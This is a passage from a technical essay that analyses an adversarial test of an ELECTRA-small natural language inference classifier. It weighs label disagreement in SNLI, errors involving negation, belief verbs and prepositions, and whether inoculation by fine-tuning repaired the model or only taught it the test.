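Even if all nine of those pairs were among the classifier's errors, it would have answered 62 of the other 91 correctly, or 68%. Its accuracy would reach 91% only if 32 of its 38 errors were on pairs with bad labels, leaving 62 correct answers out of 68. Bad labels could explain some of the fall in accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

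The restaurant example remains a valid test because the classifier's answer of "entailment" is wrong under each of three readings. If both sentences describe the same worker at the same moment, the pair is a contradiction, since a worker on top of the restaurant isn't in it. Without the same-event rule, the sentences could describe two workers or two restaurants, which makes the pair neutral. The pair is also neutral if "working in a restaurant" means having a job there, since restaurant staff can climb onto the roof.

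The lunch example also depends on time. Two men who are doing their job and only want lunch can't be on their lunch break at the same moment, but they might be ten minutes later. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists this as a source of disagreement, which arises because the annotation guidelines don't specify when to judge the hypothesis. A reader who allows for a later time, or for two different men, would answer "neutral". "Entailment" is wrong here too, because the men might not get lunch.

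Disputes about labels matter more where the classifier answered "neutral", but they do little to justify those answers. Labeling the original restaurant pair a contradiction also depends on the same-event rule, since one worker could be outside a restaurant while another is inside, and the classifier did label that pair a contradiction. Scoring the test as HANS does, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, would avoid the dispute and count only the answers that are wrong under either label.

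### How much people disagree about SNLI

All five annotators agreed that "A man is driving down a lonely road" contradicts "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people". In their study of the same-event rule, Chen and colleagues point out that the pair would probably be neutral if annotators didn't assume that both sentences describe the same event. Unanimous agreement can therefore depend on a shared convention about the task.

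In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe ChaosNLI, a dataset for which they collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI development pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of these pairs. In one, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

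The changed labels are only 3.8% of the development set, so SNLI's labels are fairly reliable overall. But the models in the study were nearly perfect on pairs with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. This supports the sceptics, because many of a good model's remaining errors are on pairs that have no clear answer. Only three annotators agreed on about 15% of the development pairs, so Achard's random draw from the test set probably included a few such pairs before he edited anything.

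People seem to confuse neutral with contradiction more than any other two labels. Chen and colleagues measured this on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs by correlating the number of votes each label received. They take a correlation near −1 to mean that people distinguish two labels well. The correlation was −0.73 for entailment and contradiction, −0.63 for entailment and neutral, and −0.08 for contradiction and neutral.

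They blame part of this on unclear reference, which they found in about 47% of a sample of 500 pairs, but their figures don't support that explanation. The correlation between contradiction and neutral was −0.61 for pairs with unclear reference and −0.23 for the rest, the reverse of what they expected. Williams and colleagues had also expected unclear reference to cause trouble when they built MultiNLI, but after they refined the instructions by trial and error, their annotators agreed about as often as SNLI's.

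Negation doesn't seem to be a major cause of disagreement either. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) used a program to tag negations, quantifiers such as "every" and "most", and related features in 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs. These features explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. Achard's added negations therefore probably didn't make his labels especially controversial, but ChaosNLI contains only pairs that had low agreement to begin with, so the result may not apply to other pairs.

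*In the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2026 study by Riedler, Orth and colleagues, suggests that Achard might not have noticed doubtful labels himself. Five people labelled 225 SNLI pairs whose original label was neutral and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They all agreed on only 105 pairs. Their confidence averaged 5.39 on those and 4.67 on pairs that split them three to two, so a person can be quite sure of a label that others reject. The study didn't include pairs originally labelled as contradictions, on which people probably agree more.

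### Tests that people find easy

The best evidence against this view comes from tests that people find easy and whose examples weren't chosen because a model got them wrong. Three people checked every pair in the set by Glockner and colleagues, and estimated human accuracy is higher on that set than on SNLI. In Nie, Wang and Bansal's test, a program swapped subjects and objects without using any model's predictions. Every model usually answered "entailment" on those swaps and people almost never did, a difference too large to be explained by human disagreement or by selecting examples that models fail.

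Not every study includes such checks. Zgreabăn and colleagues list eight earlier studies that tested models on slightly altered examples, and only three had people check every example. Bowman's objection about old models also still applies, since the models in these two tests date from 2018 or earlier. Even a fair test can consist of rare sentences, so the share $q$ remains unknown.

Achard's second reply is that errors also concentrate among similar pairs in ordinary SNLI data, which shouldn't happen if adversarial editing had created the weakness. But this evidence is weak, because his classifier did about as well on the most similar unedited contradictions as such a network does on contradictions in general.

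A human score for his own test would be better evidence, and it would be quick to get. ChaosNLI's annotators took an average of about 16 seconds per SNLI pair. At that rate, three people could each label all 100 of his examples in about 80 minutes of combined work.

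## Whether negation, intentions and prepositions cause the errors

Achard's edits added a negation, a wish or a different preposition, but in two of his three printed examples they also gave the sentences more words in common. The repeated words may have caused those errors, and the added phrase may be no harder than any other. Larger studies help separate these possible causes, especially for negation, where two experiments on ELECTRA-small seem to contradict Achard's result.

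### Negation in the training data

Negation is rare in SNLI. *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) used a program trained to detect words such as "not" and "never" and negative prefixes and suffixes. It found negation in 1.19% of SNLI's sentences and 22.63% of MultiNLI's, compared with between 9% and 30% in ordinary English, such as reviews, conversations, books and Wikipedia. SNLI has so little because it was built from photo captions, which mostly describe what a photo shows, not what is missing. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco) found a similar shortage across eight popular datasets.

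A model can often ignore the negations that SNLI does contain. Hossain and colleagues read 100 SNLI pairs with a negation and found that removing it would not change the label in 48 of them. For example, one premise describes a shirtless man performing with a baton. It entails that a man is doing something with a baton, and it would still do so if he had a shirt on.

They also checked whether the negated phrase had a counterpart in the other sentence. A counterpart appeared in 76% of the contradictions and was always affirmative. One appeared in 62% of the entailments, but two fifths of those counterparts were negative too, as when "homeless" matches "does not have a home". According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, 58% of SNLI's pairs with a negation are contradictions and 20% are entailments. These figures together give a rough estimate that the label is contradiction about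 84% of the time when one sentence denies what the other affirms.

Achard's skateboarder pair has this form, with "doesn't swim" in the premise and "swims" in the hypothesis. InferSent, the LSTM sentence encoder, seems to have learned the pattern from SNLI, since it tends to predict "contradiction" when only one of the two sentences has a negation. That prediction would have been correct here. ELECTRA-small predicted "entailment", so something else in the pair must have affected it more.

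### Words added to the hypothesis

With "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, Bhullar's model misclassified nearly all the entailments it had previously got right, but its results on contradictions barely changed. Achard's negated phrase, by contrast, made the model more likely to predict entailment. The misleading words that Verma and Agarwal put in front of the hypothesis also reduced accuracy much less on contradictions than on entailments.

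Their search program starts with a neutral word such as "the" and measures how ESIM's loss (its error, here measured against a chosen wrong label) would change if the word's embedding changed slightly. It then looks for the replacement that should reduce this loss the most:

$$\arg\min_{e'}\;(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

Here $e$ is the current word's embedding, $e'$ is the embedding of a candidate replacement, and $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient of the loss. Verma and Agarwal then tried the resulting words on ELECTRA-small. For entailment pairs, the search found "nobody" and "no", which occur mostly in SNLI's contradiction pairs. For contradiction pairs, it found "joyously" and "celebrating", which occur mostly in neutral pairs.

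The table shows how often ELECTRA-small gave each answer. Small differences between the rows mean little because the figures for the appended phrase come from Bhullar's separately trained copy of the network.

| Correct label | Change to the hypothesis | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 90.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Entailment | "and false is not true" | 6.6% | 54.2% | 39.2% |
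| Entailment | Misleading word | 25.8% | 32.9% | 41.3% |
| Neutral | None | 7.3% | 86.7% | 6.0% |
| Neutral | "and false is not true" | 1.0% | 74.1% | 24.9% |
| Neutral | Misleading word | 0.6% | 25.8% | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | None | 1.3% | 7.6% | 91.1% |
| Contradiction | "and false is not true" | 0.9% | 5.9% | 93.3% |
| Contradiction | Misleading word | 0.6% | 15.8% | 83.6% |

More of the lost entailments in Bhullar's test became neutral (1,803) than became contradictions (1,306), which is not what we would expect if the model simply treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. Bhullar suggests that the model associates unfamiliar words in the hypothesis with the neutral label, because an entailed hypothesis usually repeats or generalises the premise. If all eight words of an average SNLI hypothesis occur in the premise and none of the five added words do, overlap falls from 100% to 62%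 (8/13). The negation probably had some effect as well, since a quarter of the neutral pairs became contradictions.

Verma and Agarwal instead argue that contradictions are resistant because they contain more words that give away the label, so one misleading word can't outweigh the others. As evidence, they report that the five words most strongly tied to each label occur 312 times in total for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. These counts are too small to explain much if they come from the training set, which has about 183,000 contradictions. Weaker clues such as "sleeping" are more common and could still contribute.

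A simpler explanation, which fits the table, may be that both changes add words to the hypothesis that the premise usually lacks, and both make the model predict "entailment" less often, whatever the correct label. The model can still label contradictions correctly, because "entailment" was already the wrong answer for them. The misleading words did change some predictions from contradiction to neutral, but neither change made the model more inclined to label a contradiction as entailment. Achard's edits did, because they added words to the premise that matched the hypothesis.

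The two experiments are also weak tests of whether the model understands negation. Bhullar's test repeats a phrase from earlier stress tests by Naik and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues object that in tests like this the model only has to ignore the negation. Verma and Agarwal's edited hypotheses are often ungrammatical, and a reader might reasonably hesitate to call one like "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" an entailment.

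### Negation in the premise and in the hypothesis

Bhullar put the negation in the hypothesis and Achard put it in the premise, so the model might handle "not" differently in the two positions. Hossain and colleagues built a dataset that can be used to test this. They took 500 SNLI pairs and made three new pairs from each by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. Two people labelled every new pair and a third settled disagreements.

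The original label of a sentence pair doesn't determine its label after negation. "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers". If the premise becomes "Two people are not working on computers", the label is neutral, because they could still be near the computers. If only the hypothesis is negated, the label is contradiction.

Hossain and colleagues trained RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet, another pretrained model, on SNLI. The models scored between 89.9% and 91.6% on SNLI's ordinary development pairs.

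| Position of "not" | Entailment pairs | Neutral pairs | Contradiction pairs | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | 6.0% | 62.0% | 32.0% | 46.4% | 39.8% | 32.6% |
| Hypothesis | 21.4% | 37.6% | 41.0% | 63.6% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Both | 22.2% | 69.8% | 8.0% | 45.8% | 47.2% | 41.8% |

All three models scored 17 to 28 points lower with the negation in the premise than with it in the hypothesis. At first sight this supports the idea that position matters. But the two groups also have different mixtures of labels, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for each label. If a model's accuracy is $a_E$ on entailments, $a_N$ on neutral pairs and $a_C$ on contradictions, its scores should be

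$$\text{premise}=0.060\,a_E+0.620\,a_N+0.320\,a_C$$

$$\text{hypothesis}=0.214\,a_E+0.376\,a_N+0.410\,a_C$$

Suppose RoBERTa gets 84% of entailments, 18% of neutral pairs and 95% of contradictions right, wherever the "not" is. The formulas then give 46.6% and 63.7%, almost exactly its real scores. So the larger share of neutral pairs could explain the whole difference, even if the position of "not" has no effect. No such set of accuracies fits XLNet or BERT exactly, but the closest sets come within about four points, which is roughly the sampling error for 500 pairs.

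These accuracies are only one possible solution, but they illustrate a plausible error, which is to answer "contradiction" for a pair with a negated sentence when the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. BERT's 32.6% accuracy with a negated premise is close to the 32.0% that a program would score by always answering "contradiction". If the models do tend to make this error, a negated premise doesn't normally lead them to answer "entailment", so Achard's skateboarder error needs another explanation.

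Training on MultiNLI, where negation is far more common, nearly removed the difference between negated premises and negated hypotheses. On new pairs made from MultiNLI in the same way, RoBERTa scored 66.2% with the negation in the premise and 70.4% with it in the hypothesis. XLNet scored 63.8% and 69.8%, and BERT did slightly better on negated premises, 65.6% against 62.4%. All of these scores are well below the 83% to 88% that the models scored on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so more negation in the training data doesn't solve the problem.

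Entailment errors like Achard's do appear when the two sentences are almost identical. In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) took premises from a grammar of English and wrote 258 hypotheses by changing them as little as possible. The negation in these premises usually applies to only part of the sentence. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", for example, it applies to the number one but not to the sighting. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.58 on these pairs, compared with 0.86 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with a negation.

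Most of its errors were false predictions of entailment, but on the ordinary MultiNLI pairs it did best on contradictions. After Truong and colleagues trained it further on negated pairs, it still answered "entailment" significantly more often when the hypothesis had no negation. The correct labels don't justify this, since about a third of the hypotheses with each label had no negation. The model wrongly predicted that "Not even then did he lose patience" entails "Only then did he lose patience".

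This is some evidence that position has an effect, but nearly all the words in these pairs match as well. Position matters anyway, for the simpler reason that adding unmatched words to the hypothesis always lowers the word overlap, while adding words to the premise never does. That would make Bhullar's model answer "entailment" less often and Achard's model more often, even if "not" had the same effect in the premise and the hypothesis.

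Changing Achard's premise to "A skateboarder skates in the pool and doesn't sing" would help test this, because the new premise would still contain a negation but not the hypothesis's verb. If the model went back to "contradiction", the repeated "swim" would be the likely cause of the error. If it still answered "entailment", the position of the negation would be a better explanation.

### Negation that reverses an inference

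"She owns a dog" entails "She owns an animal". Negation reverses the direction, so "She doesn't own an animal" entails "She doesn't own a dog", and the converse is neutral. A model needs to combine the meaning of "not" with the relation between "dog" and "animal" to get these right. *ScoNe* (2023) describes NMoNLI, a set of modified SNLI sentences that tests this.

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI, and both got only 6% of NMoNLI right. This is much worse than guessing, so the models must be making a systematic error. They could be ignoring "not" and applying the rule for affirmative sentences, which gives the wrong answer every time. They could also be answering "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not", which would always be wrong because no inference in NMoNLI is a contradiction.

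Results on a second test set support the first possibility. For *FANCY*, Rocchietti, Achena and colleagues (2022) wrote 4,000 simple pairs by hand and tested a large RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. It got 189 of 222 pairs wrong when the context reversed the relation between a general and a specific word, but only 25 of 138 when the context preserved it. Some of the reversing contexts contain no negation, so a habit of answering "contradiction" after a negation can't explain the errors there. For example, the model predicted that "All seagulls fly" entails "All birds fly". That inference would be valid with "some" in place of "all", so ignoring "all" could explain the error.

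The models may have been trained on too little text with negation, so Tan and Blanco gave them additional training on Wikipedia before the SNLI training. The models had to predict from one sentence whether the next one contained a negation. Tan and Blanco used 214 negative expressions: single words such as "not", phrases such as "no longer", and words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable".

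The effect on NMoNLI was small and irregular. RoBERTa-large scored 6% at the start, 7% after training on single words, 14% after prefixes and suffixes, and 21.5% after phrases. After training on all three together, it scored 4.5%, slightly worse than at the start. More exposure to negated text therefore doesn't teach the model to reverse the inference. Word matching explains these results better than a general lack of negation in the text does, although SNLI may have too few pairs in which the reversal matters.

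Plain negation is easier. The same RoBERTa model scored 82.0% on the negation pairs in FANCY, compared with 90.2% on MultiNLI. It made errors on about a fifth of the basic negations, many of which also contained quantifiers or adverbs of time, but on only a tenth of the contrastive ones, such as "John drank not coffee but tea". Similarly, Truong and colleagues' model failed on 56% of the pairs that combine "not" with a quantifier, but on none of those where "not" applies to one half of a contrast. "Doesn't swim" is a simple negation, so difficulty with negation alone doesn't seem enough to explain why Achard's model failed on it.

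### Matching an event and comparing its polarity

To judge whether "John visited Paris" is true, given "John did not visit Paris", a reader has to notice that both sentences describe the same event and that one affirms it while the other denies it. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, write this as a formula:

$$r=m\,p_1\,p_2$$

The match $m$ is 1 if the events are the same and 0 if they aren't. The polarities $p_1$ and $p_2$ are +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The hypothesis is true if $r$ is 1, false if $r$ is −1 and undetermined if $r$ is 0. In the example, $r$ = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the hypothesis is false. A model that only matched words would in effect compute $m$ without the polarities and label the hypothesis "true", which is the same kind of error as Achard's.

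Doan and colleagues tested two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without training them on NLI data. When the premise was negated and the hypothesis affirmed the same event, Qwen3-8B got 100% right and Phi-4 Mini 90.5%. When the premise also contained two irrelevant statements, they scored 98.9% and 89.4%. Both models handled the combination in the skateboarder pair well, but the test sentences were all very simple and of one type.

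Doan and colleagues tried seven models of similar size and chose these two from the three that scored above 85% on every preliminary test. The other four scored below 60% when the premise and hypothesis described different events. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models did hardly any better on most negation tests for NLI. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), only training models to follow instructions eased the problem in the 2023 study.

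Doan and colleagues tested whether the models use the two parts of the formula by running a model on two prompts, copying a small piece of its internal state from the second run into the first, and checking whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. Copying the piece that represents whether the polarities agree gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time when the events matched. Copying the piece that represents whether the events match gave the predicted answer in about 90% of cases.

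They then started with a premise and hypothesis about different events, where the right answer is "undetermined", and tried to change the answer to "true" or "false". Changing either part alone succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, while changing both succeeded 63% to 98.5% of the time, so the two parts work together. But the part for polarity was hard to distinguish from a decision between "true" and "false", and it didn't carry over reliably between matching and non-matching events. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models literally multiply the terms.

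Models did worse on natural sentences. Doan and colleagues tested them on 155 groups of four MultiNLI pairs, one pair for each combination of affirmative and negated sentences. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the pairs right, but got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. Part of the difficulty seems to be matching the two sentences in a pair, because natural sentences can describe the same event in different words.

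### Wanting, believing and knowing

"The men want to eat lunch" can be true whether or not they ever eat. Denying the event shows this, since "They wanted to eat but never did" makes sense, while "They managed to eat but never did" contradicts itself. Rocchietti and colleagues give the example that saying "John knows it's raining" commits the speaker to the claim that it's raining, while saying "John thinks it's raining" doesn't. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive.

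A verb such as "think" or "want" usually leaves open whether the event happens, so the label is neutral unless another part of the premise settles the question. In Achard's lunch example, the question is settled because the men are still at work. A model therefore has to use the rest of the premise as well as avoid treating the wish as an event.

FANCY contains 1,000 pairs that test whether a sentence presents an event as real. A bag-of-words model got 45.1% of them right, BERT 65.2% and the large RoBERTa model 74.6%. RoBERTa's errors were spread very unevenly.

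| What the premise implies about the event | Pairs | RoBERTa's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may have happened | 416 | 257 | 62% |
| It may not have happened | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| It happened | 244 | 27 | 11% |
| It did not happen | 290 | 32 | 11% |

These counts add up to 324 errors, which would make RoBERTa's accuracy 67.6%, but the paper also reports 74.6%. One of the figures must be wrong, but a mistake this size wouldn't remove the large difference between the first row and the others.

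RoBERTa predicted that the premise "Bob believes that Twin Peaks is the best tv show ever" entails the hypothesis "Twin Peaks is the best tv show ever", but the label is neutral. The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, so the error matches the constituent shortcut that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested with HANS. ELECTRA-small made the same kind of error on the lunch pair.

Word matching can't be the whole explanation, though. The label counts suggest that the 290 pairs about events that didn't happen are mostly contradictions, and RoBERTa got 89% of them right. A model that relied only on repeated words would have labelled many of these pairs as entailments. RoBERTa must use other information, such as the main verb or a negation, to reject the hypothesis. Its main weakness is failing to recognise that a sentence can mention an event and leave open whether it happened.

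When a premise contains "believes that", a hypothesis repeating the clause that follows can be neutral even though all its words are in the premise. SNLI has almost no neutral examples like this, so training on it does little to teach a model to distinguish a repeated clause that describes a belief from one that describes a fact. The pattern therefore fits both explanations, because gaps in the data lead the model to rely on matching words.

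The labels are less certain here than for plain negation, because some readers may take "John thinks it's raining" as good evidence of rain. The same people wrote and labelled FANCY's examples, and FANCY reports no human score. It also doesn't give separate results for wishes and beliefs, so its figures support Achard's general category of abstract details more than his specific claim about wishes.

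### Inside, near and on top of

The results for places are less striking. FANCY has 148 pairs about where a person or thing is, and RoBERTa got 45 of them (30%) wrong, compared with about 10% on MultiNLI. But it did no better on the several other kinds of everyday knowledge in FANCY.

| Kind of knowledge | Pairs | RoBERTa's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 148 | 45 | 30% |
| Cause and effect | 74 | 24 | 32% |
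| Time | 182 | 64 | 35% |
| Preconditions | 146 | 53 | 36% |
| Facts about the world | 60 | 26 | 43% |

With 148 pairs, the 95% interval for the error rate on places is about 23% to 38%, so the differences between most of the rows could be due to chance. The model has trouble with everyday knowledge in general, and prepositions don't stand out as a weakness. The results aren't broken down by preposition, so they can't show whether "on top of" is harder than "outside".

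Some labels depend on convention. Rocchietti and colleagues count "John is inside his home" and "John is close to his home" as a contradiction. People don't normally say "close to" about a place they are in, but someone could argue that a man inside his home is also close to it. Achard's edits with "near" have the same problem. "On top of a restaurant" and "in a restaurant" contrast more clearly under the same-event rule.

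Prepositions are difficult for a different reason than the colours and countries in the test by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg. A person can't be in Mexico and Peru at once, regardless of the rest of the sentence, but the relation between "on" and "in" depends on the object. A passenger on a bus is in it, but a passenger on top of a bus isn't. WordNet doesn't cover prepositions, so the extra inputs that helped KIM with nouns and adjectives wouldn't help with prepositions.

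Achard's restaurant edit left the word overlap unchanged, so the more plausible cause of that error is still that the training data has too few examples in which "on top of" contradicts "in". FANCY can't confirm this, because its RoBERTa model was trained on MultiNLI and the paper doesn't count how often each contrast occurs in the training data.

Glockner and colleagues' method would test this directly. Researchers could count how many of SNLI's training contradictions contrast each pair of prepositions, then measure ELECTRA-small's accuracy on new sentences with the same pairs. They would also need matching entailments, such as "A worker is on the roof of a restaurant" after a premise in which the worker is on top of it. If accuracy rose with the number of training examples, as ESIM's did for nouns and adjectives, a lack of examples would best explain the errors. If accuracy stayed low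 even for common contrasts, the model would probably be giving prepositions too little weight.

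## Whether extra training repairs the model or only teaches it the test

If ELECTRA-small failed on the restaurant pair because SNLI has few contradictions between "on top of" and "in", a few new examples should correct the error. If the network can't represent the difference, new examples won't help. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this reasoning into a general method for finding out why a model fails an adversarial test, and Achard followed it when he tried to repair his classifier. His score rose, but further training can also raise a score by teaching the model what the test's examples look like.

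### Inoculation and its outcomes

The procedure needs a model trained on an ordinary dataset, and an adversarial dataset with a small training set and a separate test set. The researcher tests the model on the ordinary and adversarial test sets, trains it further on a few adversarial examples, and tests it again. Liu and colleagues call this inoculation because it resembles exposing a patient to a small amount of a pathogen. They varied the number of adversarial examples, up to 1,000. They stopped each run when accuracy on the ordinary development set had not improved for five epochs, so deciding when to stop required no extra adversarial data.

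| Adversarial accuracy afterwards | Ordinary accuracy afterwards | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as high as ordinary accuracy | Unchanged | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | This kind of model has a weakness that exposure doesn't cure |
| Higher or unchanged | Lower | The two datasets conflict, for example in their mix of labels or their annotation artefacts |

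Many results fall between these rows. A failure to improve is weaker evidence than it looks, because more training examples or different training settings might have worked.

### Results on the stress tests

Liu and colleagues took their adversarial data from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Naik and colleagues read 100 MultiNLI pairs that a strong sentence encoder got wrong, and traced 29% of the errors to misleading word overlap and 13% to negation. They then wrote programs to generate many examples of each problem. Liu and colleagues inoculated two models trained on MultiNLI, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, against five of the six stress tests.

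| Stress test | How the program makes an example | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Nearly full recovery |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Nearly full recovery |
| Spelling errors | Misspells one word | Little recovery |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Little recovery |
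| Numerical reasoning | Changes quantities in sentences from algebra problems | Full recovery, but lower accuracy on MultiNLI |
| Antonyms | Replaces a noun or adjective with its opposite | Not tried |

Extra training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, was enough for ESIM to recover more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on word overlap and negation, and it stayed as good as before on MultiNLI. Extra training helped much less with spelling errors. Even a version of ESIM that also reads each word letter by letter recovered little, so the problem isn't just that a misspelled word has no embedding. The length test is less informative because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on it.

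The quick recovery on negation doesn't mean that either model learned to handle negation, because a model can recover just by ignoring the same five words each time. Decomposable Attention recovered too, even though it can't use word order.

Numerical reasoning is the most instructive case. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and Decomposable Attention with 750, but both became substantially worse on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that anything could learn arithmetic from so few sentences, and they found that three rules label 82% of the examples correctly without comparing any numbers:

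- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
- If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

The inoculated models could have learned something like these rules. That would also explain why they became less accurate on ordinary examples, because MultiNLI's writers often used the same phrases to make contradictions.

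Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test because every example in it is a contradiction. A model inoculated on it could get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction", so they say their method reveals little about such a dataset. Achard's adversarial examples are also all contradictions.

### Fine-tuning on 100 edited contradictions

Achard was aware of part of this problem. He edited 100 contradictions from SNLI's training set in the same ways as his test examples, then mixed them with 100 ordinary entailments and 100 ordinary neutral pairs to keep the labels balanced. He trained the classifier on these 300 pairs for three more epochs. He used a low learning rate, which keeps each adjustment to the network small, because higher rates made the classifier worse on SNLI.

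He also fine-tuned the original classifier on 300 ordinary SNLI pairs and, separately, on only the 100 edited contradictions. In the table, "similar contradictions" are unedited contradictions from SNLI's test set with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

| Further training | SNLI test set | Similar contradictions | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 91.2% | 62% |
| 300 ordinary pairs | 89.1% | 90.6% | 62% |
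| 100 edited contradictions | 88.4% | 93.7% | 72% |
| 100 edited contradictions and 200 ordinary pairs | 88.9% | 92.9% | 75% |

Training on the 300 ordinary pairs left the adversarial score at 62%, so the improvement comes from something about the edited contradictions rather than from extra training alone. Accuracy on SNLI fell by only 0.3 points, or about 30 of the 9,824 test pairs.

Training on the mixed set recovered only 13 of the 29 points that separated the adversarial score from accuracy on ordinary contradictions. ESIM recovered more than 90% of its loss with the same number of adversarial examples, but it only had to learn to ignore one fixed phrase, whereas Achard's edits differ from pair to pair. The adversarial score was still rising as the number of edited examples approached 100, so a larger set might have recovered more.

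### What the edited contradictions may have taught

Achard concludes that he found and fixed a shortcoming of the model. He points to the SNLI contradictions in which the two sentences are similar, where accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.9% although he hadn't edited them. But a model that had become more likely to answer "contradiction" would improve on those pairs too.

The balanced labels discourage the model from answering "contradiction" for every pair, but it could still give that answer for every pair that looks edited. The edited pairs among the 300 used for training stand out because they contain added negations, wishes and unusual prepositions, and all of them are contradictions. A model could learn that a premise ending in "and doesn't swim" or "but want to eat lunch" usually goes with a contradiction, and score well on the test without comparing the two sentences any better than before.

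The scores on SNLI fit a general shift towards "contradiction". The training set with the most one-sided labels gave the best result on similar contradictions (93.7%) and the worst on SNLI as a whole (88.4%). Contradictions make up about a third of SNLI's test set, so if $\Delta_C$ is the change in accuracy on them and $\Delta_O$ the change on the other pairs, the overall change is

$$\Delta=\tfrac13\Delta_C+\tfrac23\Delta_O$$

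Suppose that accuracy on all contradictions rose by as much as on the similar ones. For the mixed set, −0.3 = 1.7/3 + (2/3)$\Delta_O$, where $\Delta_O$ is the change in accuracy on entailment and neutral pairs, so accuracy on those pairs fell by about 1.3 points. For the edited contradictions alone, the same calculation gives a fall of about 2.5 points. The assumption could be wrong, and checking it would require SNLI accuracy for each label, which Achard doesn't report.

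The balanced set produced a slightly higher adversarial score than the edited contradictions alone, which suggests that a shift towards "contradiction" is not the whole explanation. If it were, the contradictions alone should have produced the highest score. The difference is only three examples, however, and the balanced set also contained three times as many training pairs.

The missing control is a set of entailment and neutral pairs with the same kinds of edit and equally similar wording. The premise "A skateboarder skates in the pool and doesn't swim" could appear with three hypotheses:

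| Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "A skateboarder swims in the pool" | Contradiction |
| "A skateboarder in the pool isn't swimming" | Entailment |
| "A skateboarder skates in the pool and doesn't fall" | Neutral |

A model that has merely learned to associate the edited premise with contradiction would get only the first pair right. An easier check would be to fine-tune the classifier on only 100 unedited contradictions. If the adversarial score then rose to near 72%, most of the gain would come from training on the contradiction label, not from the edits.

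### Whether chance could explain the 13 points

Achard tested the model on the same 100 examples before and after fine-tuning, so the number of answers that changed matters more than the two totals. Let $b$ be the number of examples that went from wrong to right, and $c$ the number that went from right to wrong. Then $b-c=13$, but the paper doesn't report $b$ or $c$.

If fine-tuning had no real effect on such examples, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction, is then

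$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Its answer depends heavily on how many examples changed in total.

| Wrong to right ($b$) | Right to wrong ($c$) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 23 | 10 | 0.035 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.047 |
| 26 | 13 | 0.053 |
| 38 | 25 | 0.13 |

The last row is the most extreme case possible, because the classifier made 38 errors before fine-tuning and 25 afterwards. The gain is significant at the usual 5% level if at most 12 correct answers became wrong. That seems likely, because the fine-tuning was light and pushed the model towards the one label that is correct for every example in the test.

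By the same formula, the mixed set's three-point advantage is weak evidence of a real difference. Even if three answers improved and none got worse, $p$ would be 2/8, or 0.25.

A small $p$ would be evidence that fine-tuning raised accuracy on contradictions of this kind, but it would not show whether fine-tuning repaired the model, because accuracy would also rise if the model simply predicted "contradiction" more often. The $p$-value also applies only to these two trained networks. Another fine-tuning run, with the examples in a different order, might have gained more or less than 13 points.

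### Changing the test slightly

Testing a retrained model on a different version of the same problem shows more directly what it has learned. Naik and colleagues did this with negation. They added "and false is not true" to a copy of every MultiNLI training pair and retrained an LSTM encoder on the copies and originals together. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, almost as high as its 70.2% on ordinary pairs.

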